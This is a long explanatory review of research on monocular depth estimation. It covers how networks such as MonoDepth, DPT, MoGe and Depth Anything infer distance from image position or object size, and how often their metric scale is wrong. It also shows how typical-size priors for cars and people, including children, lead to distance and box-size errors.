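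Researchers first tested which image features MonoDepth relied on by changing colours and textures across whole images. Its average error was 12.4 per cent of the true distance on normal images and 13.0 per cent in greyscale. The error rose to 24.4 per cent when they painted every object in the flat average colour of its class. Variation in brightness therefore mattered much more than realistic colour.

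MonoDepth did not need familiar shapes to detect objects. It detected two triangles pasted onto the road, one with a car's texture and one plain black, and placed them at the distances implied by their lowest points. It also detected a car with its middle cut out. When only the bottom edge was removed, the two sides of the car appeared as separate thin objects.

The bottom edge mattered because nearly every KITTI image includes the shadow under a car. Van Dijk and de Croon drew shapes with bottom edges of different thickness and brightness on 60 backgrounds. A black edge at least 13 pixels thick brought the average estimated distance to within 10 per cent of the estimate for a realistic shape. A white edge did not work, although it contrasted with the road about as strongly. When they added a black shadow under the fridge and the dog, MonoDepth detected both, though it cut the fridge off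 at the gap between its doors.

So MonoDepth had learned what the underside of a car looks like rather than how large a car is.

### Why a fixed camera favours image position

KITTI's images come from a camera fixed to a car, so the focal length and camera height in the ground-contact formula are constant, and the horizon moves by only a few pixels. Each pixel row of a flat road therefore corresponds to almost the same distance in every image. A network can learn this link from every visible patch of road without recognising any object, whereas familiar size works only for objects that the network recognises.

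In *Excavating the Potential Capacity of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2021) conjecture that networks neglect other cues in favor of image position because position is informative in almost every training image, while the others are informative in relatively few. Their remedy, data grafting, joins a horizontal band of one training image to a band of another and sometimes swaps the upper and lower bands. Road can then appear at the top of the picture, which weakens the link between vertical position and distance.

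Their network's average error on KITTI was 9.3 per cent, against 9.9 per cent for a comparable earlier network. But grafting was one of three changes they made, and a lower error doesn't show that the network had started to use size.

A constant camera height explains why image position works so well, but it doesn't fully explain why the networks ignored size. In the earlier calculation, the best combination of cues for an adult 20 m away gave size 59 per cent of the weight. A network following that rule would have almost doubled its distance estimate when the figure was shrunk to a third of its height. The networks seem to have learned the easiest cue and left useful information unused, which is roughly what Peng and colleagues suggest.

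Van Dijk and de Croon leave the cause open. They name two likely causes, a lack of variation in the training images and the design of convolutional networks, whose filters respond to a pattern anywhere in the image but not at every size. The second explanation has a weakness, since a network that responds the same way everywhere should also have trouble using an object's vertical position in the image.

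If the first explanation is right, changing the camera's height should cause predictable errors. With the camera at 1.8 m instead of 1.5 m, the feet of the child at 20 m would be 90 pixels below the horizon. A network that had learned how row relates to distance at the old height would estimate 16.7 m. *CHARM3R* (2025) analyzes detectors that locate vehicles in three dimensions, and its findings are consistent with this. As the camera rises, distances that a network predicts directly become too short, while distances calculated from the ground plane become too long. The paper's system averages the two estimates.

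Depth networks lose much of their accuracy on footage from another car. *GVDepth* (Koledić, Petrović and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network NeWCRFs, trained on KITTI, had an average error of 5.5 per cent on KITTI and 33.7 per cent on DDAD, a driving dataset with different cameras. The datasets differ in focal length and streets as well as camera position, so the drop can't be attributed to camera height alone.

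Koledić and colleagues also built a network to suit each cue. One predicts the image row at which a point would meet the ground if projected straight down, and a formula converts the row to metres using the camera's focal length, height and tilt. The other, which suits the size cue, predicts depth for a standard focal length and rescales it for the actual camera. They trained both networks on each of five driving datasets in turn and tested them on the other four. The row-based network had the lower average error in 13 of the 20 combinations. Its advantage was largest when the networks were trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI, where its error was 8.3 per cent and the other network's was 18.2 per cent. But when they were trained on DDAD and tested on KITTI, its error was 22.2 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for the other network.

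However, the second network does not have to use size. It could also learn from image position, so its errors are only a loose measure of how accurately distance can be estimated from size.

In the same study, the row-based estimates were better close to the camera and the size-based ones were better at middle distances, as the geometry suggests. The row-based estimates were better again at the longest distances, which the simple geometry doesn't predict. Koledić and colleagues suspect that the row-based method benefits from having the horizon's level built in.

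### The same test on a transformer

In 2023 Mortimer repeated the experiments on MonoDepth and also ran them on DPT-Hybrid, a newer depth network. DPT is a *transformer* rather than a convolutional network. It divides the image into patches and can relate any patch to any other.

DPT still relied on the contact point, but less than MonoDepth did, and it needed both position and size for an accurate distance. Size alone did not make either network increase its estimate. These findings are hard to reconcile with a simple average in which size has a fixed weight, because size would then affect the estimates for the size-only images too. DPT may use size only when it roughly agrees with position, but the test can't distinguish that from other explanations, such as a normal-sized car being easier to detect.

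DPT also tracked changes in camera tilt better, and it detected the fridge without a shadow. When Mortimer pasted in only the middle section of a car, both networks placed it about 2 to 4 m farther away than the whole car. He suggests this is because the section's lowest point was higher in the image.

DPT differed from MonoDepth in its training images as well as its transformer design. It trained on a large mixture of datasets from many cameras before its final training on KITTI, while MonoDepth's training images were much less varied. Mortimer says that this could be the deciding factor. If so, it would support the fixed-camera explanation, since a network trained on images from many camera heights can't rely on one link between image row and distance. A fair comparison would require training both designs on the same images.

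### Black cylinders on white

*Towards Explainability in Monocular Depth Estimation* (Arampatzakis, Pavlidis and colleagues, 2023) used images with no road. The researchers rendered 23,800 images of black cylinders at various distances against a white background, intending apparent size to be the only cue. They tested published versions of three networks: Monodepth2, a successor to MonoDepth; DenseDepth; and MiDaS, which learned from a mixture of datasets and predicts relative depth rather than distance in metres.

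Arampatzakis and colleagues measured the share of the cylinders' pixels where the estimated depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. The average over all the networks was about 77 per cent. Three versions of MiDaS reached about 85 per cent when small, distant cylinders counted as much as large, near ones. The researchers conclude only that MiDaS possibly learns part of the relative-size cue, and they call for more experiments.

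Even that cautious conclusion may be too generous, because of how the researchers scored the estimates. Before comparing each depth map with the true depths, they multiplied it by one number and added another, choosing the two numbers that gave the best fit. Suppose an image contains two cylinders, at 5 m and 10 m, and a network outputs 0.4 for the nearer and 0.6 for the farther. Multiplying by 25 and subtracting 5 gives exactly 5 and 10. If the network had swapped the two values, multiplying by −25 and adding 20 would also give the correct distances. Unless the fit excludes negative multipliers, a network can score perfectly on such an image by giving the cylinders any two different values, even in the wrong order. Real depth maps vary within each object, so actual scores are lower, but 77 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing what a network that ignored size would score.

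The cylinders could not have revealed a size prior in any case, because a plain black cylinder, unlike a car, has no usual height. It could be a pencil or a factory chimney. The experiment therefore tests at most whether networks use relative size, and can't show whether a network would mistake a child for a more distant adult.

Despite these problems, a comparison between two versions of DenseDepth is suggestive. The network did well when trained on indoor images but was among the worst when trained on KITTI. The design was the same, so the difference came from the training data. The KITTI version may have depended on a road, which the white images did not contain.

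### Current depth models

The networks in these experiments are old for this field. The evidence on size for newer networks comes from experiments that were designed to answer a different question or that change several cues at once.

In *DepthCues*, Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024) tested 20 vision models for knowledge of object size. They showed each model images containing two objects and trained a small additional network to tell, from the model's internal values, which object was physically larger. They ran similar tests for five other depth cues. Depth Anything V2 had the best average across all six tests. Models that did better on the tests also tended to estimate depth better.

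This shows that the models contain the information, but not that they use it to estimate distance. Danier and colleagues say only that the models may do so. A model could represent cars as larger than dogs because that helps it tell them apart. When Danier and colleagues trained one model, DINOv2, further on the six cue tasks, its share of accurate depth pixels on an indoor dataset fell from 87.8 to 87.1 per cent. The share rose to 88.5 per cent only when they combined the new internal values with the original ones.

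*Zoom In, Scale Out* (Noor and Arifin, 2026) comes closest to testing which cues recent metric depth models use. Noor and Arifin cropped photographs and enlarged the crops to full size. This doesn't change how far away anything in the scene was, so the model's estimates should stay the same. In one KITTI image, Depth Anything V2's typical estimate for the same points dropped from 28.5 m to 7.8 m at threefold zoom. Noor and Arifin conclude that the model estimates distance mainly from how large things look.

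That may be right, but zooming can't separate the effect of size from that of position. Enlarging an image threefold also moves a point where an object meets the ground from 75 to 225 pixels below the horizon. A network that relied entirely on ground position, like the four from 2019, would make much the same mistake. Zooming also enlarges everything, including road texture and buildings, so it can't show whether the model recognises particular objects and has learned their sizes.

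*What the Averages Hide* (2026) reports that placing objects on empty tables reduced the error in overall scale for 10 of 11 metric models, and that the improvement extended to the background. The familiar sizes of the objects could explain this, but so could the texture and structure the objects added to scenes that had been mostly bare walls and table tops.

*Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests size against vertical position as a depth cue, though in vision-language models rather than depth networks. It uses rendered scenes in which the nearer of two objects can look smaller or stand higher in the image than the farther one.

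## Where do current metric depth models get their scale, and how often is it wrong?

To estimate distances in metres, a current depth model needs the camera's focal length and learned knowledge of how large or how far away things usually are. In a test of 11 recent models, even the best result put most of the picture at the wrong distance in 7.7 per cent of everyday images. Most failures across all the models had the right structure but the wrong scale. The early driving networks ignored object size. Newer models may use familiar objects to set the scale, but the evidence also fits other explanations.

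### From an image to metres

An error in the focal length has the same effect as an error in the assumed size. If a system uses a focal length *f̂* where the true value is *f*, the error law gains a second factor:

$$\frac{\hat Z}{Z}=\frac{\hat f}{f}\cdot\frac{\hat H}{H}$$

If the system overestimates the focal length by 20 per cent and also mistakes the 1.2 m child for a 1.7 m adult, it places the child at 34 m instead of 20 m. The error from the assumed height would remain even if the system knew the correct focal length.

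A network trained only on KITTI images can learn one fixed focal length. Recent models train on images from many cameras, and the survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026) lists the variation in camera intrinsics as a particularly important challenge for metric depth. Jiang, Luo and colleagues describe how recent models handle this variation in *What the Averages Hide*.

Metric3D v2 and the metric version of Depth Anything 3 use a *canonical camera space*. The network predicts depth as if one standard camera had taken every picture, and a formula then converts the result for the real camera. Metric3D v2 multiplies its output by *f*/1000, where *f* is the real camera's focal length in pixels, so an output of 20 means 20 m when *f* is 1000 and 30 m when *f* is 1500. Neither model can give depth in metres without the focal length.

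Depth Pro uses a similar conversion but can also predict the camera's field of view from the picture, which gives it a focal length when nobody supplies one. If that focal length is 20 per cent too high, every depth will also be 20 per cent too high.

UniDepthV2 computes the direction of the camera ray through each pixel, using either the true intrinsics or its own estimate of them, and uses these directions to predict the distance along each ray. The focal length affects the predicted distance, but not as a simple multiplier.

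MoGe-2 and MoGe-3 have a *separate scale output*. They first predict a three-dimensional point for every pixel, without fixing the overall scale or the shift along the camera's axis. A solver then finds the shift, and the focal length if it is unknown, that best aligns the points with their pixels. Another part of the network computes a single scale factor from a summary of the whole image, and the model multiplies every depth by it. The focal length does not affect this factor. *Co-located Mobile AR from Brief Mutual Sightings of Users* (2026), which uses MoGe-2 for augmented reality on phones, describes the absolute scale as a learned prior even when the intrinsics are known.

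The prior that sets a model's scale could be the usual size of an object such as a mug, but it could also be the usual height of a camera or the short distance from which people mostly photograph table tops.

### Eighteen evaluations

Jiang and colleagues tested 11 models on 4,406 images from seven public datasets of rooms, buildings, streets and table tops. They ran seven models both with and without the true intrinsics and four only with them, for a total of 18 evaluations. An image counts as a *failure* if fewer than half of its pixels have a predicted depth within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth.

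To separate scale from structure, the researchers computed one correction factor for each image,

$$s^*=\operatorname{median}_i\left(\frac{g_i}{p_i}\right)$$

where *g* is the true depth and *p* the predicted depth at pixel *i*. They multiplied all the predicted depths by this factor and scored the image again. If a model places everything in a room at half its true distance, *s*\* is 2. The image fails before the correction and is perfect after it.

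| Model | How it gets metres | Failures without intrinsics | Failures with intrinsics | Failures after ideal scale correction, with intrinsics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric3D v2 | Canonical camera, focal length required | – | 23.1% | 0.0% |
| Depth Anything 3, metric version | Canonical camera, focal length required | – | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| Depth Pro | Canonical camera, can predict focal length | 44.0% | 31.4% | 0.4% |
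| UniDepthV2 | Camera rays as input | 21.6% | 14.4% | 0.1% |
| MoGe-2 | Separate scale output | 20.5% | 8.1% | 0.2% |
| MoGe-3 | Separate scale output | 23.8% | 7.7% | 0.2% |

These rates give each dataset equal weight. MoGe-3's 7.7 per cent is the lowest of the 18, but its 95 per cent interval runs from 4.4 to 11.3 per cent, so the order of the leading models is unreliable. Without intrinsics, MoGe-3's public version got 55 per cent of pixels on KITTI within the factor of 1.25, where its developers had reported 85 per cent. They confirmed the difference and are investigating it.

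The 18 evaluations produced 15,085 failures. In 78.8 per cent of them the structure was intact, meaning at least 90 per cent of the pixels were within the factor of 1.25 once the scale was corrected. After the correction, 98.3 per cent of the failures no longer counted as failures. DepthVLM, which builds on a vision-language model, was an exception, with intact structure in only 17 per cent of its failures.

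The 98.3 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks, because the correction uses the true depths and no practical method could do better. The failure criterion is also stricter about scale than about structure. A scale error of more than 25 per cent puts every pixel of an otherwise perfect depth map outside the limit, but a structural error has to affect half of the pixels to count as a failure. The main finding doesn't depend on this criterion, though. Jiang and colleagues also split the squared logarithmic error of the failed images into scale and structure, without an accuracy threshold, and scale accounted for 93 per cent of it.

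Scale errors are easier to correct when they are consistent across images. On DIODE, a dataset of indoor and outdoor laser scans, Metric3D v2 failed on 99.9 per cent of the images, but it overestimated depth by a nearly constant factor of about 1.5, so dividing by a constant would correct most of the error. MoGe-2 with intrinsics had almost no average bias on the same images but still failed on 19.1 per cent, because it made some scenes too large and others too small.

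None of these numbers would show the error with the child. A child 60 pixels high and 20 wide covers less than 0.3 per cent of a KITTI image of 1,216 by 352 pixels, so a model could place every child 1.42 times too far away and still pass on every image if it got the rest of the street right. The mistake would also count as an error of structure, since rescaling the whole picture can't correct the distance to one person. The study therefore measures errors in the size of whole scenes, to which remembered object sizes may contribute, but not how often models misplace one unusual object.

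### What the true focal length repairs

Supplying the true camera intrinsics raised the average share of accurate pixels for all seven models that can run without them, by between 1.8 and 13.5 percentage points. The gain was largest on driving footage. On KITTI, MoGe-2's failure rate fell from 35.0 to 0.6 per cent and Depth Pro's from 62.1 to 6.6 per cent, so most of their failures there came from lacking the camera's intrinsics.

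The intrinsics did not improve structure. They made it slightly worse in the four models that use MoGe's solver, probably because fixing the focal length leaves the solver less freedom to fit imperfect points.

Table tops remained difficult. On HAMMER, a table-top dataset recorded at close range by a camera on a robot arm, UniDepthV2 failed on 53.8 per cent of images without intrinsics and 53.4 per cent with them. To find out whether some images are hard for models in general, Jiang and colleagues picked out the HAMMER images on which at least four of five chosen models had failed, which came to 212 of 775. Depth Anything 3, which was not one of the five, failed on 91 per cent of these and 9 per cent of the rest. It had the true focal length, so a wrong focal length can't explain its failures.

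The models also erred in the same direction. When most of the 11 models failed on a HAMMER image, 99.5 per cent of the failures were overestimates of depth. This suggests that they have learned a similar prior. But ten of the 11 build on DINOv2 or its successor DINOv3, both general-purpose image networks, and four share a solver, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 11 unrelated systems.

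The results don't fit the explanation that the models lacked close-up training images. UniDepthV2 failed on more than half of HAMMER even though its training data included close-range images of objects, while MoGe-2 failed on 24 per cent without having trained on any close-range tabletop dataset.

Larger models only partly reduce scale errors. Jiang and colleagues compared different sizes of five models, and in four of them the average scale error was 18 to 47 per cent lower in the largest version than in the smallest. The largest MoGe-3 had better structure than the smaller one, but its scale error was 14 per cent larger when both were given camera intrinsics. Even with intrinsics and the largest public version of each model, failure rates ranged from 8.0 to 31.4 per cent.

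### Objects on an empty table

HAMMER can also be used to test what in the image affects scale. In six of its scenes, the robot arm repeated exactly the same movement over a table with objects on it and over the same table empty. This gave Jiang and colleagues 371 pairs of pictures, and the two pictures in each pair share the same viewpoint, background and camera.

In these pairs, adding objects reduced the scale error of 10 of the 11 models, as mentioned in the previous section. The average failure rate fell from 49 to 30 per cent. In one pair, MoGe-2 without intrinsics was wrong by a factor of about 3 on the empty table and by only 8 per cent with objects on it. The improvement was just as large on the background alone. With only six scenes, there is moderate evidence that the average effect is real (p = 0.03 in a test for improvement only, 0.06 in a test for change in either direction).

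The improvement could come from the objects' familiar sizes or from the texture and structure they added. The results for one model, MetricAnything-DepthMap, are some evidence against familiar size. If a model used the known size of an ordinary mug to infer the right distance, adding the mug should move its estimate towards the truth, whether the estimate had been too near or too far. But adding objects made the estimates of all 11 models nearer. This improved the estimates of the ten models that had placed the table too far away. MetricAnything-DepthMap had already placed the table about 7 per cent too near on average, and with objects its estimate was 18 per cent too near. A general association between objects on a table and close-up photographs would explain this error better than accurate use of known sizes would.

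Models also often got the scale wrong when familiar objects were in view. The average model failed on 28 per cent of the 404 HAMMER images with objects. In the three hardest images, which show everyday things such as cans, tins, mugs and teapots, 10 of the 11 models placed the scene too far away.

### Posters on a board

Printed patterns had a less helpful effect. Jiang and colleagues tested models on eight sequences from TUM RGB-D, a set of recordings from a handheld camera that also measures depth. The sequences show a flat or zigzag board, plain or with printed material, from about 1 m or 2 m away. On the four sequences with print, every model underestimated depth on average. In 43 of the 44 combinations of model and sequence, the average error was larger than its variation from frame to frame. The typical model's distances were too short by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, depending on the sequence.

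The models nearly always got the shape of the board right but placed it at the wrong distance. The same models did well on an office recorded with the same camera, where 84 to 96 per cent of pixels were within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance, so the sensor did not cause the errors.

Remembered size could produce this error. A conference poster in the common A0 format is 84 cm wide, and an A4 page is 21 cm wide. A model that mistook the poster for a page would place it at a quarter of its true distance. A model that relied only partly on remembered size would place it somewhere between that and the true distance.

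However, nobody has shown that any of the models mistook a poster for a page. The eight sequences are separate recordings with different camera movements, so more than the print changed between them. Jiang and colleagues treat the result as a correlation and say a proper test would require photographing the same scene from the same viewpoint with and without the pattern.

A simpler explanation for both sets of results is that models place a scene nearer when it contains more visible detail. That would improve the estimates on HAMMER, where the models had placed empty tables too far away, and worsen them on the boards. The office recording is evidence against this, because it is full of detail and the models got its scale about right. It contains desks, chairs and monitors of ordinary size, which would help a model that relies on familiar objects. But a model could also have learned how large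 offices usually are without using any particular object in them.

### Landmarks, toys and pictures

Very large objects provide another test because, under the error law, a system that relies on typical sizes will place them too near. In *Honey, I Shrunk the Arc de Triomphe!*, Xiangli, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave MoGe-2 a tourist photograph of the Arc de Triomphe, which is 44.8 m wide. In the model's output, the arch was 18.8 m wide, while the tourists in front of it had a plausible height.

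So the model did not use the people to get the scale of the arch right. MoGe-2 multiplies all its depths by the same number, so a wrong scale alone can't explain the error. The relative depths must have been wrong too. Xiangli and colleagues had the same problem when they corrected the background of such a picture and let the foreground change with it. One person came out 3.26 m tall.

Xiangli and colleagues blame the training data. Real-world depth data in metres come mostly from laser scanners on cars and short-range indoor scanners, so models are rarely trained on the true distance of anything as large and remote as a monument. They collected about 100,000 images of landmarks and other scenes with known scale and trained MoGe-2 further on them. On test scenes held out of training, the share of accurate depth pixels rose from 37.7 to 73.8 per cent without camera intrinsics, and the model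 estimated the arch to be 43.4 m wide. On standard benchmarks the share fell from 76.8 to 73.4 per cent. They caution that the true depths for their test set may contain errors.

The original mistake could come from a prior about size (most buildings are smaller) or a prior about distance (few things are so far away). Landmarks are both large and distant, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

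Toys and scale models would separate them better. A one-tenth replica of the arch at a tenth of the distance gives almost the same picture, as long as its surroundings shrink with it. A depth model that had learned the arch's real width would place the replica about ten times too far away. Xiangli and colleagues mention such a toy scene to explain why one image can't determine the scale, but they did not test one. There seem to be no published tests of metric depth models on toys or miniatures.

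Researchers have tested depth methods on pictures of things, but to study illusions of depth rather than errors in scale. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents almost 3,000 scenes and 200,000 images of flat surfaces that look three-dimensional. These images misled every kind of depth method tested, including methods that use two or more views. *The 3D Mirage* (2025) introduces a benchmark of real-world illusions on nearly flat surfaces, each shown with its full surroundings and again with altered ones.

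Both measure false structure, such as depth inside a flat painting, but not the distance error that assuming a typical size would cause. If a poster 2 m away shows a car 30 cm high, a system that treats it as a real car 1.5 m high would place it 10 m away. Testing for this error would require comparing prints of the same car at different sizes.

### Scale from a caption

Some methods take the scale from language. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RSA*, started with networks that predict only relative depth and asked whether a description of the scene could supply the metres. Their captions list the objects in the picture or describe it in ordinary sentences. A small network turns the caption into two numbers, α and β, and the depth at each pixel is

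$$\hat Z=\frac{1}{\alpha y+\beta}$$

where *y* is the relative network's output, which is larger for nearer things. The caption therefore has to supply all the information about metres.

They compared this with three alternatives on NYUv2, a dataset of indoor photographs. The table shows the share of pixels whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth.

| Where the two numbers come from | DPT | MiDaS | Depth Anything |
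|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed pair for the whole dataset | 90.4% | 68.9% | 63.0% |
| The image | 91.4% | 72.9% | 74.9% |
| The caption | 91.6% | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| A fit to the true depths | 92.6% | 78.0% | 96.5% |

The caption did at least as well as the image with all three networks. With DPT, the caption did barely better than one fixed pair of numbers, because the rooms in NYUv2 are similar in size. With Depth Anything, it scored more than 14 points above the fixed pair but 19 points below the fit to the true depths.

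This shows that the names of the objects in a scene carry information about its scale. But the network isn't using the familiar-size cue, because a caption doesn't include how large anything looks in the image. The network can learn only that scenes with beds and lamps tend to have certain depths. A street and a model railway with the same caption would get the same two numbers.

*VGLD* (Wu and Chen, 2025) found that different descriptions of the same image can lead to different scales, and made the estimates more stable by adding information from the image itself.

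*Metric-Bench* (2026) proposes a more direct method for vision-language models in indoor scenes, which is to use an object of known size. If the structure of the depth map is right, one known length can in principle correct every depth, as Jiang and colleagues point out. If a door is 2 m high and the depth map makes it 2.5 m high, dividing all the depths by 1.25 corrects them. But someone must have measured the door. If a system assumes the usual 2 m and it is a playhouse door 1.6 m high, every distance in the scene comes out 25 per cent too large.

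## What happens when typical sizes are written into the system?

Engineers often build typical sizes into a vision system because a remembered size supplies the scale that a single image lacks. This works well for objects near the typical size, and it stopped one kind of depth network from placing moving cars at infinite distance. But detectors trained on German cars fit boxes of the wrong size to American ones, and programs that fit an adult body to everyone in a picture place children too far away. Estimating a person's age, or finding where their feet touch the ground, corrects part of that error. The main tests of these corrections measure whether people are placed in the right order of distance, which is easier than estimating their distances in metres.

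### Cars at infinite distance

A depth network can learn from ordinary video without measured distances. It predicts the depth of every pixel in a frame, and a second network predicts how the camera moved. These predictions determine what a neighbouring frame should look like, and training adjusts both networks until the predicted frame matches the real one. SfMLearner, one of the four networks that ignored object size in van Dijk and de Croon's test, learned from video.

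The calculation assumes that the scene stands still. A car driving ahead at the camera's speed breaks this assumption. Its image hardly changes from frame to frame, which in a still scene happens only with extremely distant objects. A network that places the car at infinite distance therefore predicts the next frame almost perfectly, so training pushes it towards that answer.

Casser, Pirk and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Monocular Depth and Ego-motion Learning with Structure and Semantics*, used a size prior to prevent this. They first added a third network that predicts how each object moves. That alone doesn't settle the distance, since a near object moving a little and a distant object moving a lot can change the image in the same way. So they also gave each object category a height *p* and calculated an approximate distance from the pinhole formula:

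$$D_{\text{approx}}=\frac{f\,p}{h}$$

Here *h* is the height in pixels of the object's mask, an outline that a separate program draws. A *loss* is the quantity that training reduces, and Casser and colleagues added a term to it that compares this distance with the network's own predictions:

$$L_{\text{size}}=\sum_i \left\lVert \frac{D_i-D_{\text{approx},i}}{\bar D} \right\rVert$$

*D_i* stands for the predicted depths inside the mask of object *i*, and *D̄* is the average predicted depth of the whole image. Without the division by *D̄*, training could reduce the term by shrinking all depths and heights together.

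Suppose the car ahead is 20 m away and 75 pixels high in the image, with a focal length of 1000 pixels. If the system uses 1.5 m as the typical height of a car, the distance calculated from it is about 20 m, and a prediction of 500 m adds a large penalty.

Training adjusts the category heights along with the networks. Parked cars probably drive much of this adjustment for the car category. The video gives a reliable depth for them, so the car height can settle at a value that agrees with that depth, and the same height then applies to moving cars. Video from one camera doesn't determine absolute scale, so only a car's height relative to the rest of the scene matters.

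On KITTI, where few objects move, the new parts reduced the average error only from 14.2 to 14.1 per cent. On Cityscapes, a driving dataset with many moving objects, the error was 14.5 per cent, compared with 22.2 per cent for a version that lacked the motion network but continued training on the test video. These figures reflect the combined effect of the motion network and the size term. The separate evidence for the size term is a set of example images in which the car ahead gets a plausible distance.

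The size term acts only during training, when it would pull the estimated depth of a child in the category "person" towards the distance at which an adult would look equally tall. The finished network receives an image with no mask and no category height, and nobody has shown that it judges distance from an object's size. It could have learned to reproduce the size-based distances from the position of a vehicle's wheels in the image, the cue used by the networks in van Dijk and de Croon's test. Casser and colleagues report failures on new objects such as a tank truck, but they don't trace these to the size term.

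### Distance from a predicted size

A *3D object detector* draws a box around each object, with a position, a size and an orientation in metres. Some camera-based detectors, including GUPNet++, use the object's size every time they estimate a distance. The network estimates the object's physical height *H* from its appearance, estimates its apparent height *h* from the image, and uses *fH*/*h* to calculate the distance, where *f* is the camera's focal length.

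Having the network estimate each car's height is more flexible than assuming one height for all cars, because the network can learn that vans are taller than hatchbacks. But an image of a car doesn't contain its height in metres, so the network has to infer the height from what kind of car it appears to be. For an unfamiliar car model, the network will probably estimate a height close to those in its training data.

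Underestimating a car's height causes a distance error that grows with range, while underestimating its length causes a constant one. The formula gives the distance to the nearest surface, so for a car seen from behind, a detector has to add half the car's length to reach its centre. If it underestimates the length by 0.9 m, it places the centre 0.45 m too near at every range. If it underestimates the height by 15 per cent, it places the car 3 m too near at 20 m and 9 m too near at 60 m.

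### German and American cars

Average car size differs enough between countries for this to matter. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compared KITTI, a dataset recorded around Karlsruhe, with four newer datasets recorded mostly in American cities. The average car was 1.53 m high and 3.89 m long in KITTI, compared with 1.79 m high and 4.80 m long in Waymo, which was recorded in Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco.

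Part of that gap comes from labelling, because Waymo counts vehicles of every kind as cars. But cars sold in the United States are also larger than those sold in Germany. Over four years, they averaged 1.75 m high and 5.15 m long, compared with 1.49 m high and 4.40 m long in Germany.

Wang and colleagues trained detectors on each dataset and tested them on the others. The detectors used only LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances directly, so the study shows errors in the size of the box drawn around a car, not distance errors caused by assuming a familiar size. The scanner measures only the near side of a car, so the detector has to use what it learned from its training data to estimate where the far side is.

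The score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many cars the detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is more than 70 per cent of the space the two fill together. The table gives scores for fully visible cars within 30 m.

| What the researchers did | Trained on KITTI, tested on Waymo | Trained on Waymo, tested on KITTI |
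|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| Replaced predicted sizes with true sizes | 77.1 | 78.2 |
| Added the average size difference to each predicted box | 16.2 | 3.9 |
| Resized the cars in the training scenes and trained further | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| Trained further on ten labelled scenes from the new place | 70.9 | 67.0 |
| Trained on the new place from the start | 85.3 | 82.5 |

The detectors found cars in other countries but drew inaccurate boxes around them. When Wang and colleagues required much less overlap between predicted and true boxes on KITTI, detectors trained on other datasets did about as well as the one trained on KITTI. Giving the predicted boxes the cars' true sizes closed 89 per cent of the performance gap for the detector trained on KITTI and tested on Waymo.

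The main correction, which the researchers call *statistical normalization*, requires only the average car size in the new place. They stretched or shrank each training car, including its laser points, by the difference between that average and the average in the training data. Then they trained the detector further on the altered scenes. Average sizes from sales figures worked almost as well as those from the dataset.

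Adding the difference to the finished boxes worked badly because the detectors' size estimates had already moved part of the way towards the new sizes, so the addition overshot. The detectors were combining the laser data with what they had learned, as the people who judged dice and Rubik's cubes combined what they saw with what they remembered.

A camera-based detector that relied entirely on KITTI's average height would also get the distance wrong. It would place an average Waymo car 20 m away at 17.1 m. A detector that relied on Waymo's average would place an average KITTI car at the same distance at 23.4 m, which is the more dangerous error. Either error would show up quickly in benchmarks. Even with a perfect size and orientation, a box 4.8 m long fails the overlap test if it is more than 0.85 m too near or too far, and a 15 per cent distance error exceeds that limit for a car only 6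 m away.

Correcting the average size does not account for variation within a country. A detector with the right average for Phoenix can still be wrong about the smallest car there. Wang and colleagues found that pedestrian sizes differ less between datasets, and they expect the correction to help less with pedestrians. But because some pedestrians are children, their sizes vary a great deal within every city.

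### Children with adult bodies

Some programs reconstruct the whole body of each person in an image. Many use SMPL, a model of the adult body in which a few numbers for shape and pose determine the surface. The program adjusts these numbers until the model's joints line up with those of the person in the image.

A good match doesn't prove that the size is right. If the program gives the 1.2 m child a 1.7 m adult body and moves it from 20 m to 28.3 m, the joints line up just as well. The mistake shows only from the side. With the camera 1.5 m above a flat road, the feet of the enlarged body would be 0.6 m under the road. A 1.9 m adult given the same 1.7 m body would be placed too near, with feet 0.16 m above the road.

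*HDNet* (2020) describes a network for locating people in three dimensions. The network's distance estimates tended to be wrong for children and relatively short people, according to the paper, because such estimates rely on the typical scale of human bodies.

#### Putting the feet on the ground

*Body Size and Depth Disambiguation in Multi-Person Reconstruction from Single Images* (Ugrinovic, Ruiz and colleagues, 2021) used the ground to correct body sizes. The researchers started with bodies fitted by an existing program. A depth network and a program that labels the ground gave them the slope of the floor. They then changed each body's size and position to bring its ankles close to the floor while keeping its joints lined up with the image.

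On 3DPW, a dataset of people filmed in everyday places, this raised the share of pairs of people placed in the right depth order from 76.1 to 85.0 per cent. The share in the right height order rose only from 51.3 to 55.8 per cent, and guessing would give about 50. Many of the pairs may have been adults of similar height, who are hard to rank. With a different starting program and dataset, the share in the right height order fell from 52.8 to 49.7 per cent. Ugrinovic and colleagues give no separate results for children.

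Their method also keeps one remembered size. The slope of the floor doesn't determine its distance below the camera, so they place the floor at the ankles of one reference person, at the distance the starting program gave. If that person were the child given an adult body, everyone in the scene would come out 42 per cent too far away and 42 per cent too tall. The depth order would still be correct, so the test couldn't detect the error. The ground constraint also fails for someone who is jumping.

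#### Estimating age

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Putting People in their Place*, gave the program a body model that can change with age. Their system, BEV (for "bird's-eye view"), predicts where people would stand on an imagined map seen from above. It also predicts an *age offset* α for each person, which blends an adult body (α = 0) with an infant one (α = 1):

$$T=(1-\alpha)\,T_{\text{adult}}+\alpha\,T_{\text{infant}}$$

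*T* is the basic body shape before the program adds individual shape and pose. Above α = 0.8, BEV uses a separate infant model because adult shape variations distort such a small body.

Few datasets contain measured heights and distances for children, so Sun and colleagues collected about 7,600 images and labelled nearly 25,000 people by age group and by order of distance from the camera. More than a fifth of the people were babies, children or teenagers. Each age group has a range of offsets, such as 0.45 to 0.75 for children, and training penalises only offsets outside the range. This allows for children who are taller than some adults.

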